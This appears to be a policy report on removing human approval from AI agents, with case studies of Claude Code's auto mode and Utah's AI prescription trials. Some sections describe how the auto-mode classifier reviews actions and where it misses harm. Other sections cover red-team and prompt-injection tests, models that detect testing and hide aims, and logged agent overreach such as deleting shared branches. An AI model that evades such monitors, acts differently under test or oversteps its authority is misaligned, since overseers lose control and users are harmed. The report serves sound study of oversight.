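Both example profiles in the draft expire after one month, or sooner if something important changes. A profile ordinarily becomes void if the company moves the agent to a new domain, gives it more consequential actions, removes a critical control or alters which agents may delegate to others. A new model or new software around it also voids the profile if the change could affect behaviour that testers examined.

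The shop can collect enough evidence in a month for ordinary refunds, but not for trade refunds. It pays about 200 ordinary refunds a day, or 6,000 a month, so it could collect 3,000 checked cases before the profile expires. For trade refunds, it would need about 135,000 clean cases, and it gets only a few a week. Collecting them would take thousands of months, far longer than the record stays valid, so trade refunds should stay at T2.

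Profiling every agent separately is also impractical where staff build them by the thousand. The American bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. For such cases, Hsu and colleagues propose a profile for the platform, which limits what any agent built there can do. This profile covers only containment, so it doesn't show whether the agents do good work. One breach of the limit would void every profile that depends on it, which is harsh but logical because a fault in shared permissions could appear in all the agents at once.

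In the plan's next step, two institutions would check whether they describe the same agent in the same words. Companies would then compile profiles for real agents and measure how much work that takes. The plan allows for abandoning the idea if the profiles take too much work or don't help anyone decide.

### What other forms of assurance can prove

Companies already have other ways to show that they manage agents carefully, but most of these methods cover the company or the product rather than a particular agent's work.

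| Practice | What it can prove | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Following Singapore's guidance | The organisation has adopted recommended controls | Usually the organisation itself |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The organisation has a well-structured system for managing AI | An accredited certifier |
| Independent benchmark tests | A model or product performs at some level on standard tasks | University researchers or a benchmark body |
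| Incident reporting | Certain failures happened and somebody noticed | The organisation first, then whoever receives the report |
| Recovery tests | The organisation can stop and repair the failures it rehearsed | Usually the organisation, sometimes an auditor or regulator |

Singapore's guidance from the Infocomm Media Development Authority is voluntary, so a company can claim to follow it without doing so. The country's central bank went further for finance in July 2026, with a reference model in which software checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action and keeps a log that reveals tampering. These records could prove that a refund passed the checks, but not that the shop owed the customer a refund.

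Experts broadly agree on what good practice looks like. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research and its companion report (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) set out ten principles for managing agents, including minimal permissions, testing before deployment, the ability to interrupt an agent and human oversight. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the main report. But the evidence behind the principles varies a good deal, and practice is least settled where several agents work together or depend on outside suppliers. Agreement on a principle also doesn't show how much harm following it prevents.

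To certify an organisation to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, an outside certifier examines its roles, policies and processes. A shop with an excellent procedure for approving new agents could therefore pass even if its refund agent makes frequent mistakes.

Some newer schemes assess the agents themselves. In June, the non-profit Responsible AI Institute (2026) launched TrustX for Finance, which lets banks test agents in a simulated environment before live use. Banks classify each agent by its autonomy, authority and reach, and collect evidence that auditors and regulators can inspect. The launch announcement describes what the scheme will do but gives no results. MLCommons (2025) has a prototype scheme that moves a product to a higher level as it meets reliability thresholds for a specific task, such as staying within set boundaries.

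Benchmark tests are useful partly because the testers usually don't sell the agent. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found moderate gains in reliability on highly structured tasks and hardly any on open-ended ones, which is a reason to relax review first on narrow tasks. It also found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. The order can matter a great deal for refunds, because an agent that pays before checking the purchase date may lose the money even though it took all the right steps. A benchmark result is still only a starting point for the shop, because its own tools, policy and permissions affect what the agent does.

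Incident reports provide evidence from real use, which simulated tests cannot. They are weak evidence of safety because companies can report only the incidents they detect. They also need a common definition of an incident, which EY's and McKinsey's surveys lacked, and a count of the agent's actions. They are more useful for identifying which controls to add. Bengio and colleagues conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

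Recovery tests are probably the most underrated evidence, because a company can rehearse a wrong payment on any working day instead of waiting for rare errors to occur. Suppose the shop proves that it can recover nine in ten mistaken trade refunds in full. The average loss falls from £50,000 to £5,000, and the number of clean cases it needs falls from 135,000 to 13,500. That is still too many for this shop, but a busier one might manage it. EY's small group of organisations with monitoring, error detection and recovery reported these abilities themselves, and nobody tested them.

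Rehearsals should include an agent that keeps running but makes wrong decisions. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the OCC warns its examiners about systems that stay operational while taking inappropriate actions. It suggests tested fallback procedures, shutdown switches and ways to compensate customers. A drill that covers only a power cut would miss the case in which the refund agent is running normally but paying a fraudster.

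### Where the law requires a person

Some decisions require human oversight however much evidence there is about the agent. The main example is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it.

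Article 14 ties the amount of human oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and context. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so monitoring the system and being able to interrupt it could be enough in some settings. Its strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

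The European Commission's *AI Act* includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing people for loans among its high-risk uses. Refunding a customer for a kettle presumably isn't high-risk.

These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. As Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't count on another delay. The extra time should allow the EU's standards bodies to finish the relevant standards. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), regulators will presume that a provider who follows the published standards complies with the corresponding duties.

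The rules generally apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Companies often replace the models their agents use, so much will depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. UK law permits such decisions more widely but keeps similar rights.

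These rights apply whatever the agent's error rate. If a lender moves its loan agent from T2 to T3, the refusals that nobody reviews become solely automated decisions, even if the agent is more accurate than the staff it replaced. The lender then needs people who can reconsider a refusal when a customer objects. If the agent stays at T2, the UK regulator still doesn't accept rubber-stamping, so the logs and planted errors from a profile could help the lender show that its employees are meaningfully involved.

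US bank guidance is much less demanding. On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of statistical models. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2, and the OCC published the same guidance with its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and it isn't enforceable. So it doesn't require a person to approve an agent's actions or give banks a standard for removing that approval. The regulators said they would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

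By October, the regulators were asking banks directly whether people remain involved in key decisions, what stops agents from exceeding their authority and how banks can shut the agents down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times.

The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which refers to AI as "Super Intelligence". Under the OCC's (2026) approach, controls may grow stricter as the possible consequences of failure increase. A simple agent that can start transactions may therefore need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework also covers the quality of review. A reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject an action, and simply clicking a button may not count as meaningful oversight, according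 to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*.

This framework isn't binding either. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's analysis from 30 November, notes that the framework mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do, and that the April guidance still excludes generative and agentic models. A bank that wants to drop a human approval step must therefore make its own case to its examiners. A tested profile might help, though the OCC hasn't adopted one.

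### Conduct under test and conduct in use

The main objection to all this evidence is that an agent may behave differently in use than it did in testing. This is partly because test customers are more predictable than real ones, and a simulated payment system may never time out. Hsu and colleagues propose reporting how closely the test matched the real deployment alongside each result, which would help readers see the differences but wouldn't remove them.

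A harder problem is that current models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues describe this ability, along with others that undermine human control, as a major practical challenge for safety testing. They note that a model that detects a test may understate its harmful capabilities or conceal unintended aims, so a good result may not carry over to real use.

For the shop, this casts some doubt on even a genuine record of live refunds. If an employee approved every payment in the agent's 3,000 clean cases, the shop has no evidence yet of how the agent acts alone. The shop can get some without risking much money by removing approval for a small share of refunds, with a low cap, and checking all of them afterwards.

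Continued monitoring adds evidence from real use and can reveal changes that happen after testing. Checking a random sample of live refunds would show whether the agent makes mistakes more often than it did in testing. Activity logs could record attempts to use a forbidden tool, even when software blocked them. But an agent that uses only permitted tools can still pay the wrong refund, so someone also has to compare its decisions with the right answers.

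The shop can also look for signs that the agent behaves differently in tests. It could give the agent the same claim twice in a sandbox, once labelled as a test and once written like an ordinary request. If the decisions differed, the shop would have reason to distrust the agent's test results. Matching decisions would be less informative, because the agent might have recognised both claims as tests.

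Monitoring protects the shop only if a bad result changes what the agent may do. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a supplier releases a new model, the bank suspends the agent's profile pending new tests, and its governance committee sees the suspension the same day. The shop would need to be able to return refunds to human approval just as quickly. To do that, it would have to keep employees who still know how to judge refund requests.

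## Cases in which human approval was removed or restored

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most Claude Code users to approve each action by default. New sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions now start in auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode began as a preview that business teams could switch on, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists it as the default on every plan in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Sessions still start with manual approval at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health data.

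Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its staff's agents went too far. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Each agent was trying to finish its job, so Anthropic tuned the reviewer mainly to catch overreach and honest mistakes. The reviewer should also stop an agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page or pursues a goal of its own.

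### What happens to a proposed action

Suppose a programmer at the online shop asks Claude Code to fix a rounding error in the refund page and tidy up afterwards. Claude Code checks each action the agent proposes against its rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies usually decides the outcome.

Programmers can set rules that forbid an action, allow it, or require their approval. Auto mode applies these rules first, but it sets aside very broad ones, such as a rule allowing every Python program, and keeps narrow ones, such as a rule allowing the project's own tests.

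Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project then go ahead without review, so the agent can open the refund code and correct the sum. Anthropic reasons that the programmer can inspect such edits later through version control, the software that records changes to a project. Edits to certain protected files still go to the reviewer.

The reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, checks nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. In the original design, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage seldom runs.

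The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the file contents so that hidden instructions in them can't reach it. Including both made the classifier worse at catching overreach in Anthropic's tests. But without them, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up or guessed the number of a job it cancelled on a shared computer.

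When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason, usually the name of the rule it broke, and looks for a safer way to finish. For example, an agent that is tidying up might try to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. The default rules block this. The programmer can lift the block, but she has to name the branch rather than just tell the agent "you can force-push", and her permission normally covers only that one action.

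She can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier enforces them even when its default rules would allow the action. But it rereads the limits from the conversation each time, so one can disappear when the software shortens a long session to save space, which makes a written rule forbidding the action safer.

In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If no user was present, Claude Code originally ended the run at that point, but according to the current documentation, it now skips the blocked action and keeps working.

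Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. This removes another chance for human involvement that might have prevented some of the overreach the classifier has to catch.

### The first error rates

For its first published test, Anthropic took harmless actions from its employees' ordinary work and overreaching actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later. It artificially generated a third set of actions, which were attempts to leak data.

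| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Attempts to leak data missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also caused most of the missed overreach by allowing dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but counted weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

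The sample has only 52 overreaching actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. If those cases are also harder for a model to spot, the 17% estimate is too low.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is overreach, 10,000 actions include ten such cases, and the classifier would stop about eight of them. It would also block about 40 harmless actions, so about five in six blocks would be mistakes. This is tolerable in programming because the agent usually finds another route, but a refund agent that wrongly refused 40 customers would do more harm.

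These figures describe an early version of the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now usually runs on Claude Sonnet 5 and has many more rules. Under the reliability profiles that Hsu and colleagues propose, a change like that could invalidate the old results.

### Attacks by outside testers

Before changing the default, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI-safety company, to look for weaknesses. In a two-week trial, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some that worked. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and added rules on handling sensitive data.

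Apollo tested the new version of the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the previous version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the previous version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The 7% miss rate includes attacks that Anthropic had studied while improving the classifier. If the unseen attacks also started at a 12% miss rate, the new rate on them would be 0.5 × 12 + 0.02 × 88, or about 7.8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

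A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and other content could make an agent leak data or commit fraud. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. But with all permission checks off, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was 0.09%, so the test provides little evidence about what auto mode adds.

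The same evaluation shows a much clearer benefit from an automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time when the reviewer checked its actions, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation that it resists hidden instructions. He describes a software package with instructions for the agent to download files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper secretly sends the user's data to an attacker. The command looks routine, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

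### Independent tests on harder tasks

University researchers Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since tested something close to Willison's example in *Shall We Approve?*. They built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run an ordinary-looking tool that also deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

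Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access, records what the command did, and uses a model to check whether the user's request covers those effects. If so, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the copy to its earlier state. In one task, a command to update a database also deleted three tables. Caper's record showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command.

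With Caper in place, only 6.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Caper wrongly blocked the command in 2.0% of the matched safe tasks, compared with 3.9% for auto mode. Harm fell less on a broader set of 682 tasks, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

This comparison tests auto mode's design more than the product, because the agent and the reviewing model both came from other companies. Wu and colleagues also designed the hidden-harm tasks, which suit a system like theirs. Still, both systems used the same models, so the large gap is good evidence that reading a command is often not enough to judge it. Auto mode did much better in Anthropic's test with paid testers, probably partly because the commands in that test were plainly dangerous.

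Trial runs would help less with the shop's refund agent. Caper can restore a file but can't recover money that has left the shop's account, so a trial would need a simulated payment system.

In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode for a different weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests about managing software systems in which the goal was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. For example, a request to clean up old branches may leave it uncertain whether shared branches are included. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

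Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits inside the project, so the classifier never received them. Among the 160 it reviewed, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks its decisions were of almost no use for telling the two apart.

Ji and colleagues made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, and they don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. Their result shows that a miss rate depends on the kind of task as well as on the reviewer. Anthropic has since partly addressed the problem of unreviewed edits by having the classifier check some of them later, when the agent commits them to the project's history or sends them to a shared store. For instance, the classifier blocks a change that would send passwords elsewhere when the code runs.

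### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from ordinary work and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and auto mode also had lower rates at every other level of severity. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data.

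The comparison may be skewed because users chose their own mode and because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose 100,000 sessions ran in each mode, and 63 in each were flagged and ended in serious harm. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares of flagged sessions that ended in serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for example, the system also flagged sessions because a command was blocked.

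Session length may favour auto mode instead. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, they have more chances to go wrong, and the difference per action could be larger than the figures suggest.

Anthropic could have run a better test by switching a random half of its users to auto mode a few weeks before the others and comparing the harm across all sessions in both groups. Business users of auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, but people who adopt a new mode early may be more productive anyway. Random assignment would also help show whether auto mode caused the difference.

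Anthropic ran or commissioned all the tests it used to justify the new default, and it benefits when customers let the agent run longer. But it is fairly open about the limits. It advises human review of high-stakes changes and describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully.

### Users who brought approval back

Some of auto mode's keenest users restore human approval for particular work. Vorwerck, who writes for Anthropic, interviewed engineers at three customers. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the business-software company Gusto, turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action himself. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen set auto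 mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

A vendor selected these customers, so their cases don't show how common such exceptions are. The exceptions do fit the experiment by Pochampally and colleagues, in which students wanted an agent to ask before emailing a professor. Zhou's and Magnussen's exceptions concern other people, while Kunsman's concerns the size of the possible damage.

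Gusto reports that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block, which Vorwerck presents as a sign that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions under review has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block (1 − 0.996²⁶). Kunsman says the blocks he saw made sense, but Gusto would have to check a sample of all its blocks to estimate how many were right.

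### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

Utah set conditions in advance for removing a doctor's approval of repeat prescriptions. In the state's trial, an AI system made by the start-up Doctronic assesses these prescriptions. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title.

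A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against pharmacy records and asks about side effects, her condition and her other medicines. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the trial covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections.

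Doctronic proposed the review process, and the state accepted it. The AI office can't approve such a trial alone, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agency that regulates the profession, in this case Utah's licensing division, must also sign.

Sources differ on when the system can renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, reports that doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals reach a pharmacy, and review those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the system handles that class by itself. If there were 20 classes, the second version would require 5,000 reviews.

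On either account, 250 cases are too few to rule out rare dangers. If the system overlooks a serious drug interaction once in 1,000 renewals, the chance of seeing even one such error in 250 is only 22% (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰).

About three months after Doctronic's prescription-renewal system launched in Utah, a clinician still had to authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Early news coverage had described the system as renewing prescriptions without a doctor. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the cases in which its system and the doctors disagreed as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk, but an outside security test had found weaknesses that a determined attacker might use. In October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to the Hungarian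 news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board had demanded that Utah suspend the trial immediately (Fierce Healthcare, *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*). The board had learned of the agreement only after the parties signed it. In reply, the state pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, and it let the trial continue (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026).

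After five months, the system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. So in about 6% of all cases, the system would have renewed a prescription that the doctor wasn't ready to renew. Doctors also judged 31% of the referrals overcautious.

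The 91% agreement rate is hard to judge. According to slides from the State of Utah, doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with each other, so a higher rate may not be achievable. But the doctors judged each renewal using information the system had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a medicine and the pharmacy records didn't show it, the system and the doctor could both approve a dangerous combination, and the case would count as agreement.

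Access to a patient's full health record would reduce that risk. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make that access a condition of the trial. The state's slides list changes including stronger record requirements, outside checks on Doctronic's data, clearer terms on liability and the removal of one drug from the approved list, but HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two drugs were removed. Utah tightened the trial while doctors were still approving each renewal, and no serious injury had been publicly reported.

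### Stricter terms for a lower-risk treatment

Utah set more exact terms for a newer trial with the start-up Nolla Health, which began offering acne treatments in October 2026. Nolla's software selects a treatment based on photographs of the patient's face and the patient's medical history. It can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Unlike Doctronic's system, it can prescribe a drug the patient has never used.

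| Stage | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Every prescription, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 400 | Every prescription, in a weekly review afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A sample of at least 10%, once a month |

To reach the next stage, the software must agree with the doctors in at least 95% of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a reason why a patient must not have the drug or needs a doctor at once. These conditions come from the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The state must also approve the move. Nolla met the licensing board before the trial began, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

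The rule on hard stops is better because a high average can't make up for a dangerous mistake. But 100 patients may include very few who test that rule. If five have a reason not to take the drug and the software catches all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients, by the formula that gives the shop 3/*n* for large samples. Nolla could add artificial cases, such as a simulated patient who reports an allergy to the cream.

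The last stage would also be slow to reveal a new fault. Finding a fault that affects 1% of cases would take 299 checks, which at a 10% sample means about 3,000 prescriptions. That delay is easier to accept for acne cream than for heart medicine.

### What counted as enough evidence

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | At least as safe as an average user approving actions | Benchmarks for each phase, including agreement with doctors | 95% agreement with doctors and no missed hard stops |
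| Who judged it | Anthropic, partly with outside testers it hired | The state's AI office and licensing division | The same agencies, with a doctor chosen by the medical board |
| Who reviewed each action in October 2026 | The classifier, by default | A doctor | A doctor |
| How approval can return | The user, an administrator or Anthropic can switch auto mode off | The AI office or the company can end the agreement at any time | The trial lasts a year unless the state renews it |

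Anthropic compared its classifier with what users do, which is a low standard because its paid testers approved so many dangerous commands. Utah compares its systems with doctors who are supposed to be reviewing carefully. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the AI office expects companies to report how often the AI and its human reviewers disagree, along with a measured rate of disagreement among human reviewers. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it also compared auto mode with attentive programmers.

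Measuring the software by how often it agrees with doctors also has a flaw. If the software correctly refuses a renewal that a hurried doctor would have approved, the disagreement counts against it. A system can therefore match the doctors on this measure but never score higher than they do. Anthropic's test with planted commands doesn't have this limit, because the right answer is known and either side can score higher.

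Utah kept the decision away from the company that profits from it, but relied on that company's data and added outside checks only later. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned that once an organisation accepts an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the same scrutiny. Anthropic has already changed the model behind its classifier, and nobody else had to approve the change because Anthropic judges its own evidence.

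Auto mode is the easiest of the three to reverse. A programmer can return to manual approval with a keystroke, while Utah would have to end or amend an agreement. But restoring approval doesn't undo earlier harm. It won't recover a deleted database, and a patient may have been taking an unsuitable drug for weeks before a later review finds the mistake.

The triggers for returning to human approval can also miss harm. Auto mode hands control back after the classifier blocks too many actions, but dangerous actions that it allows don't count towards either limit, so an agent whose harmful actions all get through will never trigger the return. Doctronic has to report complaints and any harm it becomes aware of, but this could leave out a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse on a drug that a doctor would have stopped after a blood test. Utah's planned after-the-fact review of every renewal could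 catch some of these patients, while Claude Code's users have to look for the damage themselves.
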